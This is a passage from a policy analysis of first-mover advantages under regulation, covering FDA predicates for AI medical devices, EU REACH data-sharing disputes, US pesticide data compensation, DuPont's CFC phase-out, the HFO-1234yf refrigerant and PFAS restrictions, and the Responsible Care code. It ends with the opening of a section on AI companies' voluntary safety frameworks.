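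In 2013 Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the implant's predicates in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found a chain of 95 devices spanning more than five decades, going back to metal hips from before 1976 that surgeons had largely abandoned because they failed too often. No manufacturer in the chain had been required to show in patients that the design worked. In 2016 the FDA began requiring full premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips.

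Companies that followed IDx-DR were in a better position, because the special controls required them to produce clinical data, and both Eyenuk and AEYE Health compared their products directly with the original. But that was a result of the evidence in the first application. If IDx had submitted only a laboratory test on stored photographs and the FDA had accepted it, later companies could have pointed to that standard. An almost identical version of the software had scored 97% for sensitivity in such a test, about ten percentage points higher than in doctors' offices. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a related comparison in its clause on "similarly safe" models.

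### Predicates for AI devices in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has tried to steer companies toward better predicates without changing the law. In 2018 it noted that almost a fifth of 510(k) clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old. In draft guidance in 2023, it advised companies to prefer predicates that had performed at least as well as expected and had no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. The advice isn't binding, so a company can still choose an older or weaker device that remains legally on sale.

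The choice matters more as AI devices multiply. The FDA's public list had passed 1,200 devices by mid-2025, most of them cleared through the 510(k) route. AI software also changes after it goes on sale, which makes it less clear what a later company's device should be compared with. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which lets a maker carry out specified updates without filing again. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025. IDx's 2018 application included a similar protocol for software changes, but that protocol set out when a new filing was necessary and did not approve changes in advance.

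If a predicate has such a plan, the law requires the FDA to compare the new device with the predicate as it was before the planned updates. The first company's updates therefore do not automatically raise the standard for later devices.

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 instead sets out what the agency expects in applications for AI devices generally, including how the maker developed and tested the model, how well it works for different groups of patients and how the maker will monitor it in use. Such guidance could reduce the procedural uncertainty that pioneers face, as the stent guidance did for stents. It could also make the quality of a new device's evidence depend less on what the first company submitted.

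The binding rules for retinal software have not changed. In August 2026 the eCFR still listed the six special controls from the IDx-DR decision, which set no minimum accuracy. The higher pass marks in the AEYE-DS trial came from comparison with IDx-DR's results, and a new applicant may still name the 2018 version of IDx-DR as its predicate.

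## Chemical registration: who owns the safety data

Eyenuk and AEYE Health could compare their software with IDx-DR, but each still had to run its own clinical trial. A chemical company can often rely on a rival's tests, with the rival's permission, because a pure substance is the same whoever makes it, which is not true of stents or AI models. If the law requires a toxicity study before anyone can sell a substance, and lets the company that paid for the study refuse to share it, that company can keep others out without a patent. A competitor could repeat the study, but that takes time and money, and kills more animals to learn something already known.

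Letting everyone use the study for free would remove the barrier, but then no company would want to be the first to pay for one. The EU and the United States both make later companies pay the company that funded the study, but on very different terms.

### One dossier per substance

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before selling it. Below 10 tonnes, the company needs only basic tests. From 10 tonnes it must also assess the substance's safety in use, and the law requires longer and more expensive studies at 100 tonnes and again at 1,000. Substances already on the market had registration deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018, with the largest quantities due first.

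For those substances, registration worked as follows:

1. Companies planning to register the same substance joined a substance information exchange forum (SIEF) and checked that their products really were the same.
2. They agreed on a lead registrant. Often a few active companies formed a consortium to do the work while the rest waited.
3. Before running a new test, a company had to ask the others whether a study already existed. If one did and it had used vertebrate animals, the company had to request it instead of repeating it. The owner then had a month to prove what the study had cost.
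4. The lead registrant submitted a joint dossier with the hazard data for the substance.
5. The other companies each bought a "letter of access", which let them refer to the joint data, and filed a short dossier about their own business and product.

If the owner of an animal study and a later company cannot agree on terms, ECHA can let the later company refer to the study. The owner can then claim an equal share of the cost in a national court. Twelve years after a company submits a study, others can use it for registration without paying.

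3E, a compliance information company, reports that 13,620 companies had submitted 88,319 dossiers for 21,551 substances by the last deadline, or about four dossiers per substance. According to ECHA, groups of companies jointly registered 83% of substances at the 2013 deadline. Each group had one lead registrant and an average of 2.9 other members.

Leading a registration is an advantage only if other companies register too and pay their share, and many companies did not want to lead. The European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), a study by outside consultants, quotes a large manufacturer that expected to lead about 20 registrations in 2018. Fewer than 2% of the companies the manufacturer had contacted said they might register too. It estimated that studies would cost about €70,000 for a substance in the lowest tonnage band and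 €250,000 in the next, and feared having to pay most of that alone.

### What later companies paid

ECHA's fees were modest for small quantities. Under the scale in force at the 2018 deadline, a large company in a joint registration paid €1,304 in the lowest quantity band and €25,274 in the highest, and a company with fewer than ten employees paid €65 in the lowest. The data and the work of organising the registration cost far more. The consultants estimated the average cost of a 2013 registration at €66,000 per company and €153,000 per substance. Only 86 companies gave enough detail for these estimates, and costs varied widely.

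How much a letter of access cost depended on how the companies divided the bill. The consultants modelled a registration costing €200,000, of which €110,000 went on administration, such as meetings, contracts and contact with customers. Many agreements split administration equally. With five companies, each pays €22,000, which amounts to very different sums per kilogram in the first year:

| Company | Tonnes a year | Share of administration | Cost per kilogram |
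|---|---|---|---|
| Lead registrant | 2,000 | €22,000 | €0.011 |
| A | 1,000 | €22,000 | €0.022 |
| B | 200 | €22,000 | €0.11 |
| C | 20 | €22,000 | €1.10 |
| D | 2 | €22,000 | €11.00 |

Company D pays the same amount as the lead registrant, but a thousand times as much per kilogram. Of the three methods the consultants compared, dividing nearly all costs according to tonnage produced the smallest gap, but the smallest company still paid the most per kilogram.

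Two other common terms favoured large or early companies. A corporate group with several subsidiaries could buy one letter for all of them, which left fewer companies to share the cost. Many agreements also raised the price of a letter each year, often by 10%. Some interviewees told the consultants that by 2013 a letter for 100 to 1,000 tonnes cost almost as much as one for over 1,000 tonnes had in 2010. Inflation had not exceeded 3.1% in any of those years, though some interest was fair because early registrants had tied up money that later ones had not.

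One small manufacturer told the consultants that registering its remaining 20 to 30 substances would cost between €1 million and €3 million, far more than its annual profit. A very small importer said it had lost about 20% of its turnover when about five substances disappeared from the market. These accounts come from 31 replies to a follow-up questionnaire, so they are examples of the problem and don't show how common it was.

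In a survey by ECHA, most small and medium-sized registrants seem to have had a good experience of data access and cost-sharing. Many had nevertheless paid for data they did not need, and very few of them had started a dispute. The Chemical Regulations Self Help Group warned its members about lead registrants that demanded a secrecy agreement before quoting a price.

### What the lead registrant decides

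The joint dossier makes the lead registrant's scientific choices the starting point for every other registrant. One of these choices is the hazard classification, for example whether a substance irritates the skin or may cause cancer. The classification determines the label warnings and many workplace precautions.

The lead registrant also sets the derived no-effect level, the exposure below which it expects no harm. It picks a key study and divides the highest dose that caused no harm by safety factors. For example, if rats showed no harm at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day in a 90-day study, ECHA's usual factors for workers would be 4 and 2.5 for differences between rats and people, 5 for differences among workers, and 2 because the study was short. Their product is 100, so the level would be 1 milligram per kilogram a day. If the lead registrant had instead chosen a study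 with no harm at 50 milligrams, the level would be half as high, and companies with poor ventilation might have to rebuild their plants.

For larger quantities, the safety report also describes how customers may use the substance safely. Companies often share this report, though the law does not require them to. If the report leaves out a use that matters to a smaller company's customers, that company or its customers have to assess the use themselves.

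A company can submit some or all of the joint information separately if joining would be disproportionately expensive, if it would have to reveal commercially sensitive information, or if it disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of information. It must still share animal studies. The Commission's consultants asked 46 companies why they had opted out in 2013. Cost was a reason for 48% of the large companies and confidentiality for 43% of the smaller ones. Only 11% of all the companies disagreed with the lead registrant's choice of data.

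The survey is a poor guide to how often companies opt out, because some respondents described something else, such as not having registered yet. The European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) reports that companies filed completely outside the joint registration, in breach of the rules, for about 2% of fully registered substances. Almost every later company therefore joined the common dossier, but they may have done so because joining was cheaper or easier than arguing with the lead registrant, not because they agreed with the contents.

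### The 2016 rules and the Acid Orange 7 dispute

REACH had always required companies to set the cost of sharing safety data in a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" way, much like the FRAND promise in telecoms, but it did not explain how. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) added detail after the system had worked less well than expected at two registration deadlines, especially for small companies.

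Under the 2016 rules, an agreement must list each item of data with its cost and the legal requirement it meets, and justify administrative costs separately. A company pays only for information it must submit itself. Every agreement must include a way to refund earlier registrants when new ones join. If the companies cannot agree on how to divide the cost, each pays an equal share. Members of existing agreements could unanimously waive some of these terms, but the waiver does not bind newcomers.

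A dispute over the dye Acid Orange 7 tested these rules. The lead registrant, REACH & Colours, belonged to a network that was registering more than 500 dyes. Four Italian and Dutch companies wanted access to its data to register the dye at 1 to 10 tonnes. After more than four years of negotiation, they took the dispute to ECHA in April 2017 and won. REACH & Colours appealed.

The ECHA Board of Appeal's *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2019) examined the price item by item:

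| What the lead registrant did | What the Board decided |
|---|---|
| Withheld the titles and authors of the studies | Not transparent, because a buyer could not tell whether it needed them or already had access |
| Recorded administrative costs by activity, not by dye | Acceptable, given the number of dyes |
| Included the costs of running the consortium and of a chemical safety assessment | Unfair, because the four companies were not members and did not need the assessment |
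| Raised the price of a letter by 8 percentage points a year | Unfair and discriminatory, because the rate had no link to actual costs and the money went only to earlier registrants |
| Added 15% of each study's value, partly to cover the risk of failed tests | Unfair, because the tests already existed and most were older than REACH |

The Board upheld the four companies' right to refer to four animal studies, but its decision came more than ten months after the last registration deadline and did not set a price. The Board noted that a national court could still allow the lead registrant to recover the costs that the registrant said the surcharges covered. In another case, the ECHA Board of Appeal confirmed in 2020 that only national courts can decide what an equal share amounts to, so a company can win access before it knows what it will owe.

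The Commission's 2018 review counted 61 such disputes by January 2017. ECHA took the small number as a sign that the forums had worked relatively well. That is partly convincing, but a company that needs a €10,000 letter may overpay rather than fight for years. Some disputes also involved large groups of companies, one with more than 70 members.

### US pesticides: exclusive use, then payment

US pesticide law gives the first company much stronger protection. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) requires companies to register pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), usually with extensive safety studies. Since 1978, a company that registers a new active ingredient has had ten years in which competitors need its permission to rely on its studies.

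After that, a competitor can rely on a study if it offers to pay. The duty to pay ends fifteen years after the first company submitted the study, so for the original studies it usually lasts no more than about five years beyond the exclusive period. Some studies do not qualify for exclusive use, including many that the EPA later demands for older ingredients. Competitors can rely on these from the start, but the duty to pay lasts the full fifteen years. If the companies cannot agree on an amount within 90 days, either can ask for binding arbitration. A competitor that refuses to take part or to pay loses its registration, and an owner that refuses to take part loses its right to payment.

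Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on safety data for its pesticides, argued that this scheme took its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that the data could be property, as trade secrets under state law. But it found no taking for data submitted after the 1978 changes, because companies knew the terms and accepted them in return for a registration. For data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law had promised more secrecy, the government's use could count as a taking, and Monsanto could then seek compensation. The Court also accepted that avoiding duplicate research and making market entry easier was a legitimate public purpose.

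In *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985), pesticide companies objected to the arbitration itself. Courts could review an award only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct, and the companies argued that the Constitution entitled them to have a judge decide. The Supreme Court upheld the system, reasoning that Congress had created the right to payment as part of a public programme and could choose a quick way to settle the amount.

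FIFRA doesn't specify how much compensation is due. In one early case, arbitrators gave the first company half the cost of its tests and a royalty on its competitor's sales. ECHA's Board of Appeal limits compensation to actual costs. The difference makes some sense, because a new pesticide ingredient takes years of research, and the exclusive period helps pay for it. Most of the chemicals registered under REACH had been on sale for decades, so there was little invention to reward. But ten years is a long time to keep competitors out, particularly if a patent has expired and the study is the only remaining barrier.

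### Whether sharing lowered the barrier

A letter of access is cheaper than a new set of studies, so sharing data must have lowered the barrier compared with a system in which every company did its own testing, but it did not remove the barrier. The Commission's first review of REACH, in 2013, linked registration costs to greater market concentration and higher prices.

By the last deadline, companies had registered 21,551 substances, compared with the 30,000 expected before REACH took effect. According to ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as REACH passes final milestone* (2018), some companies had chosen not to register parts of their range. ECHA also thought that production in Europe might have changed since the original forecast. The difference of 8,449 is therefore not a count of substances that REACH drove off the market.

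The evidence from the 2013 deadline is also mixed. Companies had planned to register 3,103 substances, and 933 were still unregistered at the deadline, but other companies registered 828 that nobody had announced. In one of the consultants' surveys, 31% of companies said a substance they used or sold had disappeared because of the 2013 requirements. Some companies would have dropped old products anyway, and others may have registered the same substance later.

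Most companies also told the consultants that they had absorbed the cost, while about 20% had raised prices. By Salop and Scheffman's reasoning, a large company that absorbed the cost probably gained little unless rivals left the market. One small manufacturer complained that some companies were using REACH "as a barrier to competitors or newcomers". That may well be true in some markets for specialised chemicals, but nobody has compared enough of them with similar unregulated markets to know how many.

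After leaving the EU, Britain set up its own chemical register, but its regulator had no access to the EU's dossiers, and companies often had to negotiate again for the right to use the same studies in Britain. The government extended the deadlines for submitting data after industry objected to the cost, and the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC Opinion* describes a further extension while the government considers a new model. *Information on evaluation activity in 2025*, from the British regulator HSE, reports that most dossiers submitted by the end of 2025 contained little data, so the regulator still lacks studies that already exist.

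### Whether the shared data are good enough

REACH requires the same tests however many companies pay for them, so sharing did not lower the formal standard. The Commission's 2018 review reports that the quality of the data rose and the estimated risks fell in a study that followed a sample of substances from before REACH. It also reports that companies adopted stricter classifications for more than 700 substances that may cause cancer, genetic damage or harm to reproduction.

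But many dossiers lacked required information. ECHA issues a registration number once a dossier is complete, and checks only some dossiers for compliance with the law. In 2016 it examined 156 dossiers for high-priority substances and drafted 805 requests for missing information. It had chosen substances of concern, so these figures overstate the problem in an average dossier. Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) reports that 214 checks in 2025 led to 208 requests, and that ECHA found 70% of the replies it received that year sufficient.

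A mistake in a joint dossier affects every company that relies on it. The 2025 checks covered 196 substances and about 1,200 registrations, or roughly six for each substance. If the lead registrant leaves out a study, all the companies in the joint registration sell the substance without it, though one check can also correct all their registrations. Companies also need to have the same substance to share data, and 70% of ECHA's evaluation decisions in 2016 asked for more information to identify the substance.

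Dossiers also go out of date. As of May 2016, companies had never updated about 29,000 of them (64%), and ECHA called the slow rate of updates the most significant barrier to the law's aims. A lead registrant has little reason to pay for a new study that might reveal a hazard in its own product. The other registrants also have little reason to ask for one, since they would share the cost.

The Commission had planned a full revision of REACH since 2020. In 2025 it discussed ending registrations after ten years unless companies renewed them, and letting ECHA revoke the registrations of companies that broke the rules. Both ideas would have dealt directly with outdated dossiers. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a draft that September. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that the environment commissioner,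 Jessika Roswall, told the European Parliament on 27 April 2026 that the Commission would not propose the revision. According to pinfa's *REACH revision abandoned* (2026), the Commission was instead considering simplifying the rules through committees of member states and improving enforcement for imports.

Chemical industry associations welcomed the decision. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* cites a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory of 93 Commission meetings with industry and 14 with civil society. The count shows who had access, not whose arguments decided the matter, and the scrutiny board had already rejected the draft. Companies can now keep their registrations without regular renewal. This benefits the whole industry, including the small companies that paid most per kilogram to join, and gives the lead registrants no particular advantage over them.

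## Chemical bans and industry codes: CFCs, refrigerants and Responsible Care

Under REACH, a company can keep selling a registered chemical as long as it supplies the required data. A ban ends sales of the chemical and benefits companies that have a replacement. In the 1980s DuPont stood to both lose and gain from a ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), because it was the world's largest maker of them and one of the few companies able to make substitutes.

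### How DuPont came to support limits

CFCs, which DuPont sold as Freon, cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronic parts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine destroys ozone, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont had more than half of US CFC production capacity in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's.

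DuPont resisted limits for more than a decade, then changed its position twice in 18 months:

| Date | Science and policy | DuPont's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Consumer goods companies drop CFCs from aerosols, and US regulators move against them | Calls limits premature, but promises to stop production if credible research shows a significant threat |
| Early 1980s | The National Academy of Sciences cuts its forecast of ozone loss to 2–4% | Stops funding research on substitutes |
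| September 1986 | Scientists disagree about the cause of the ozone hole, discovered over Antarctica in 1985 | Supports an international limit on production |
| September 1987 | Countries sign the Montreal Protocol, which halves production by 2000 | Supports the treaty, but sees no scientific case for immediate cuts |
| March 1988 | An international panel reports winter losses of up to 6% over the northern hemisphere | Announces that it will stop making CFCs |

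The 1986 change followed an internal review. Two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, found that growing CFC use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the decline in aerosol use. They concluded that further growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested, and senior managers agreed that production should not rise.

### Science and profit

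DuPont credited the science for its 1988 decision to end production. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, recalled that the company had not hesitated once hard evidence appeared, and another executive told Congress that nobody had discussed money during the week of the decision. The timing supports them. McFarland was the only industry member of the panel that reported the northern losses, and within a week of the report, DuPont's management accepted his and Steed's advice to end production.

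Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's commercial interests had largely settled the matter two years earlier. The company had made little money on its two main CFCs since the late 1970s. Falling aerosol sales had left US manufacturers with too many factories, and CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade. Substitutes would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so few competitors could follow, and DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. At five times the price, revenue would rise by half even if sales volume fell by 70%.

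Customers would not pay that price while CFCs were available, so the new market depended on governments. Refrigerator makers had little reason to object, because the refrigerant was a small part of their costs. Some observers also suspected that DuPont was worried about expiring patents, but company officials denied it. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the advantage DuPont expected came from its research capacity and its early, limited progress on substitutes.

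Neither scientific evidence nor the prospect of profit is enough by itself to explain DuPont's support for limits on CFCs. Firm evidence that chlorine caused the ozone hole arrived only after the Montreal Protocol, a year after DuPont first supported limits. The prospect of profit was not new in 1986 either. DuPont had identified substitutes by the late 1970s but dropped the work because it saw no market for them. European producers had the same long-term interest in substitutes, yet they accepted limits reluctantly and only if they left room for growth.

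By 1986 the science had made regulation likely. The ozone hole alarmed the public, and DuPont expected strict US rules. American manufacturers had already lost an estimated 20% of the world market because European governments refused to copy earlier US action on aerosols. A treaty would bind European competitors too. It would probably also be milder than a US law, since DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition and the EPA wanted ten. Having substitutes also made regulation attractive to DuPont. This resembles the models in which a firm with lower compliance costs helps bring about a stricter rule, except that DuPont wanted a slower transition than the regulator did.

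### The result for the ozone layer and for DuPont

The treaty worked. In 1990 its members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and the United States later moved its deadline up to the end of 1995, with DuPont's encouragement. By 2022 countries had phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. According to that year's scientific assessment for the United Nations, the ozone layer was expected to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

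DuPont gained less than it had planned. Electronics manufacturers, which had bought its most profitable remaining CFCs, switched to cleaning with water or to processes that needed no cleaning rather than wait for a substitute. Congress taxed away part of the extra profit from scarce CFCs. It also limited HCFCs, a family of less harmful substitutes with which DuPont had planned to meet up to 40% of future demand for CFCs. The clearest losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, which could not make the new chemicals. The 1990 agreement promised those countries money and easier access to technology, but did not require DuPont or anyone else to license its processes.

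The company later repeated the strategy with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, a DuPont manager says that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

### A limit of 150 and a refrigerant that met it

Most car air conditioners of the 1990s used an HFC called R-134a. Over a century, a kilogram of it warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, a ratio known as its global warming potential. In 2006 the EU adopted a directive that bans refrigerants with a global warming potential above 150 from new passenger cars and small vans, in stages from 2011 to 2017.

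The directive names no substance, so in principle any company could offer a refrigerant that met the limit. Carbon dioxide has a global warming potential of 1, but it works at much higher pressure and needs a different system. Carmakers wanted a gas that would work in the systems they already built, and Honeywell and DuPont had one, HFO-1234yf (also called R-1234yf), with a potential of 4 or less.

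Carmakers and suppliers evaluated the refrigerant HFO-1234yf between 2007 and 2009 in a research programme run by SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards. They tested whether the gas was toxic or could catch fire, estimated how often a leak might injure someone, and concluded that it was safe to use. Carmakers had no legal duty to follow that conclusion, but any that preferred another gas would have had to do much of the same work alone. The evaluation therefore probably helped make HFO-1234yf the industry's default.

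Honeywell and DuPont agreed in 2010 to cooperate on production, and Refindustry's *The antitrust investigation over cooperation between Honeywell and DuPont has closed* describes them as the only producers. Arkema, a French competitor, complained to the European Commission, which opened formal proceedings in December 2011. One allegation, similar to the one in the Unocal case, was that Honeywell did not disclose its patents and patent applications during the evaluation and then refused to license them on fair terms.

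Carmakers also disagreed about safety. Daimler reported in 2012 that the gas had ignited in its crash tests, and refused to use it. The Commission's research centre reviewed the question and found no evidence of a serious risk in normal use, according to S&P Global's *EC's conclusion HFO-1234yf refrigerant is safe vindicates Honeywell and DuPont* (2014).

The Commission sent its formal objections in October 2014. IIR's *European Commission questions Honeywell/DuPont R1234yf collaboration* quotes the Commission's preliminary view that the companies' 2010 agreements on R1234yf "may have limited its availability and technical development". DuPont said it had complied with the law. The objections covered only joint production, as Cooling Post noted, so the Commission did not pursue Honeywell's conduct during the evaluation.

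In 2017 the US Federal Trade Commission closed its own investigation without action. The same year Arkema filed a second complaint, in which it asked for a fair licence, according to CHEManager (2017). The two companies had been suing each other over patents since 2009. Cooling Post's *EC ends R1234yf antitrust investigation* reports that the European Commission eventually ended its case too.

The case ended without a ruling on whether Honeywell had misled the evaluators or the partnership had held back supply. This is fairly common. *The Curious Case of the European Commission's Missing Antitrust Jurisprudence* (Heim, 2021) found that over 20 years the Commission had closed 20% of its investigations into single dominant companies without any finding. The closure did not clear Honeywell, but it left the complaint against the company unproven. The dispute also concerned the evaluation and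 the production agreements, not how the EU had arrived at the limit of 150. The two companies clearly profited from the limit, but that is not evidence that they influenced it.

### The same refrigerant under a different definition

HFO-1234yf met a definition based on warming, but it also counts as a PFAS under the definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2021. PFAS are a large group of fluorinated chemicals often called "forever chemicals". With a few exceptions, the OECD definition covers any substance with at least one fully fluorinated methyl or methylene group, meaning a carbon atom bonded to three or two fluorine atoms and to no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine. HFO-1234yf contains such a group. It breaks down in the air within weeks, but it forms trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which lasts a very long time in water.

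| Refrigerant | Approximate warming potential | Meets the EU limit of 150 | PFAS under the OECD definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-134a | 1,400 | No | Yes |
| HFO-1234yf | 4 or less | Yes | Yes |
| R-152a (flammable) | 120 | Yes | No |
| Propane (highly flammable) | 3 | Yes | No |
| Carbon dioxide (high pressure) | 1 | Yes | No |

In January 2023 authorities in Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed an EU-wide restriction on PFAS under REACH, with exemptions for some uses. ECHA's expert committee on risk finished assessing the proposal in March 2026 and found that treating PFAS as one group was scientifically justified, as EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026) reports. ECHA's committee on costs and benefits adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. The Commission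 must now draft the restriction, and the member states will vote on it. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the legislation is due in early 2027, so HFO-1234yf remains legal for now.

The risk committee considered leaving refrigerant gases out of the PFAS restriction. According to White & Case's *Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward*, it accepted that the gases are generally of low toxicity and that some warm the climate less than others, but kept them in because they are very persistent and mobile and make up a large share of PFAS emissions. The campaign group EIA's *European Chemical Agency supports EU-wide restriction on ‘forever chemicals’* gives the committee's estimate of these emissions as about 40,000 tonnes a year, plus almost 20,000 tonnes from transport, including car air conditioning.

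The producers have argued for a narrower definition or separate treatment. While the five national authorities were still preparing the proposal, Honeywell (2021) told them it disagreed with including HFOs and HFCs in the definition. In its 2023 submission to ECHA, Honeywell conceded that HFO-1234yf "formally falls within the definition" and objected to assessing all PFAS as one group. Chemours (2023), which took over DuPont's refrigerant business, argued that the EU's existing rules on fluorinated gases were the best tool. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Chemical reaction* (2025) calls Chemours the most prolific lobbyist on PFAS.

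The disagreement has brought old opponents together. Honeywell, Chemours and Arkema all belong to EFCTC, the European producers' group. A manager from Arkema, who chaired the group, and a director from Honeywell presented its case against restricting the gases under REACH (EFCTC, 2021). Arkema had wanted a share of the market for HFO-1234yf, and a PFAS restriction would shrink that market for every producer.

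Their argument about overlapping rules has some merit. EU law on fluorinated gases already bans several uses, and the risk committee accepted that the five countries had not allowed for falling leaks, so their emissions figures may be too high. EFCTC's *PFAS Restriction* (2026) quotes extracts from a draft opinion in which the committee on costs and benefits agreed that a second ban would be inappropriate for some uses. But the committee noted that the existing law targets warming, not persistence, and still considered a REACH restriction the best measure. EEB's *Overlap is not duplication* summarises a November 2026 study for campaign groups, which estimated that gaps in EU law allow continued use of up to 40,000 tonnes a year.

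For cars, the disagreement is now mainly about timing. The draft opinion found that some vehicles already use refrigerants that are not PFAS, but that manufacturers can afford to redesign the cooling system only when they develop a new model. Industry groups want at least 13 years for light electric vehicles and 20 years for other types. Chemours supports the longer timetable and points out that the switch from R-134a to HFO-1234yf took more than 15 years, although the new gas needed few changes to the car (Climate Control News, *Chemours calls for F-Gas extension*, 2026). Propane would need new safety controls, and carbon dioxide can reduce an electric car's range in hot climates. These difficulties are real, and a long transition would also give Chemours more years of sales.

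A separate dispute concerns the scientific definition of PFAS. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which sets chemical terminology, has a project to define the term. *Scientists’ statement on the chemical definition of PFASs* (Sigmund, Young and Wang, 2025) defends the OECD definition and expresses concern that some people want IUPAC to endorse a narrower one for political or economic reasons. The New Lede's *Alarm sounded over effort to redefine PFAS chemicals* (2025) reports that the narrower version would leave out fluorinated gases, TFA and fluorinated polymers. A reply in the same journal as the statement, *Comment on “Scientists’ Statement on the Chemical Definition of PFASs”* (2025), calls these concerns unfounded and stresses that IUPAC makes no regulatory recommendations. The EU can write its own definition whatever IUPAC decides, but a narrower IUPAC definition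 would give companies a respected authority to cite.

### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

Chemical companies have also tried to set rules for themselves. In the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The most damaging event was the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 practices on subjects such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

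Each company set its own targets, as AI developers later did in their voluntary safety policies, and reported its own progress to the association. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but gave no amount, so a company could in theory have complied by using less office paper. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody by the time of King and Lenox's study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

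King and Lenox used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members of Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated each plant's normal yearly emissions from its size and part of the industry, and scored it by how far it was above or below that level. Each company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by plant size.

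Companies with high emissions for their size and type of business were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully in 1990, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The results are therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up members' improvement, but weak evidence that it slowed them down.

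The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a company could truthfully advertise large reductions under Responsible Care. It took a comparison with non-members to show that the programme had probably not caused them. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

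King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, which most observers consider effective. The institute could pass its findings to the government regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. They conclude that a code probably needs penalties, administered by outsiders who know enough to judge each company's performance.

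After 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, stopped relying only on members' own reports and began to require certification by outside auditors. But the auditors check whether a company has the management procedures the code requires, not whether it emits less than its competitors. King and Lenox's results apply only to the period before certification, so they can't show whether certification reduced pollution.

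### Where the cases differed

Scientists can measure CFCs in the air without help from manufacturers. Governments could check production because there were few manufacturers and the industry already had a reliable reporting system, which DuPont had helped to develop. The Montreal Protocol backed its limits by restricting trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. Responsible Care's members faced no comparable check or penalty before the program introduced certification.

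The EU's refrigerant limit was just as easy to measure and enforce, since a carmaker cannot sell a new model without official approval. It led carmakers to replace a strong greenhouse gas with a very weak one in millions of cars. But it addressed only warming, so a refrigerant could meet the limit and still add to the TFA in water.

How much of their advantage the first companies kept depended largely on what their customers could use instead. DuPont lost its electronics customers because cleaning with water worked well enough and no patent prevented it. Carmakers also had an alternative, but it required redesigning their air conditioning, so most bought refrigerant from Honeywell and DuPont.

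## From voluntary AI safety policies to US state law

Responsible Care remained a voluntary code, but parts of the AI developers' safety policies became state law within about two years. Legislators dropped most of the stricter duties that companies opposed. They also added several duties that Anthropic, the first company to adopt such a policy, had left out of its own proposed law.

### The companies' own promises

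Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted AI models into safety levels, modeled on those used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and listed the controls each level required. If a model reached a level before the controls were ready, Anthropic would pause. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which scored models from low to critical in four areas of risk, such as cyberattacks. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and aimed to put it into practice by early 2025. The framework defined "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection.

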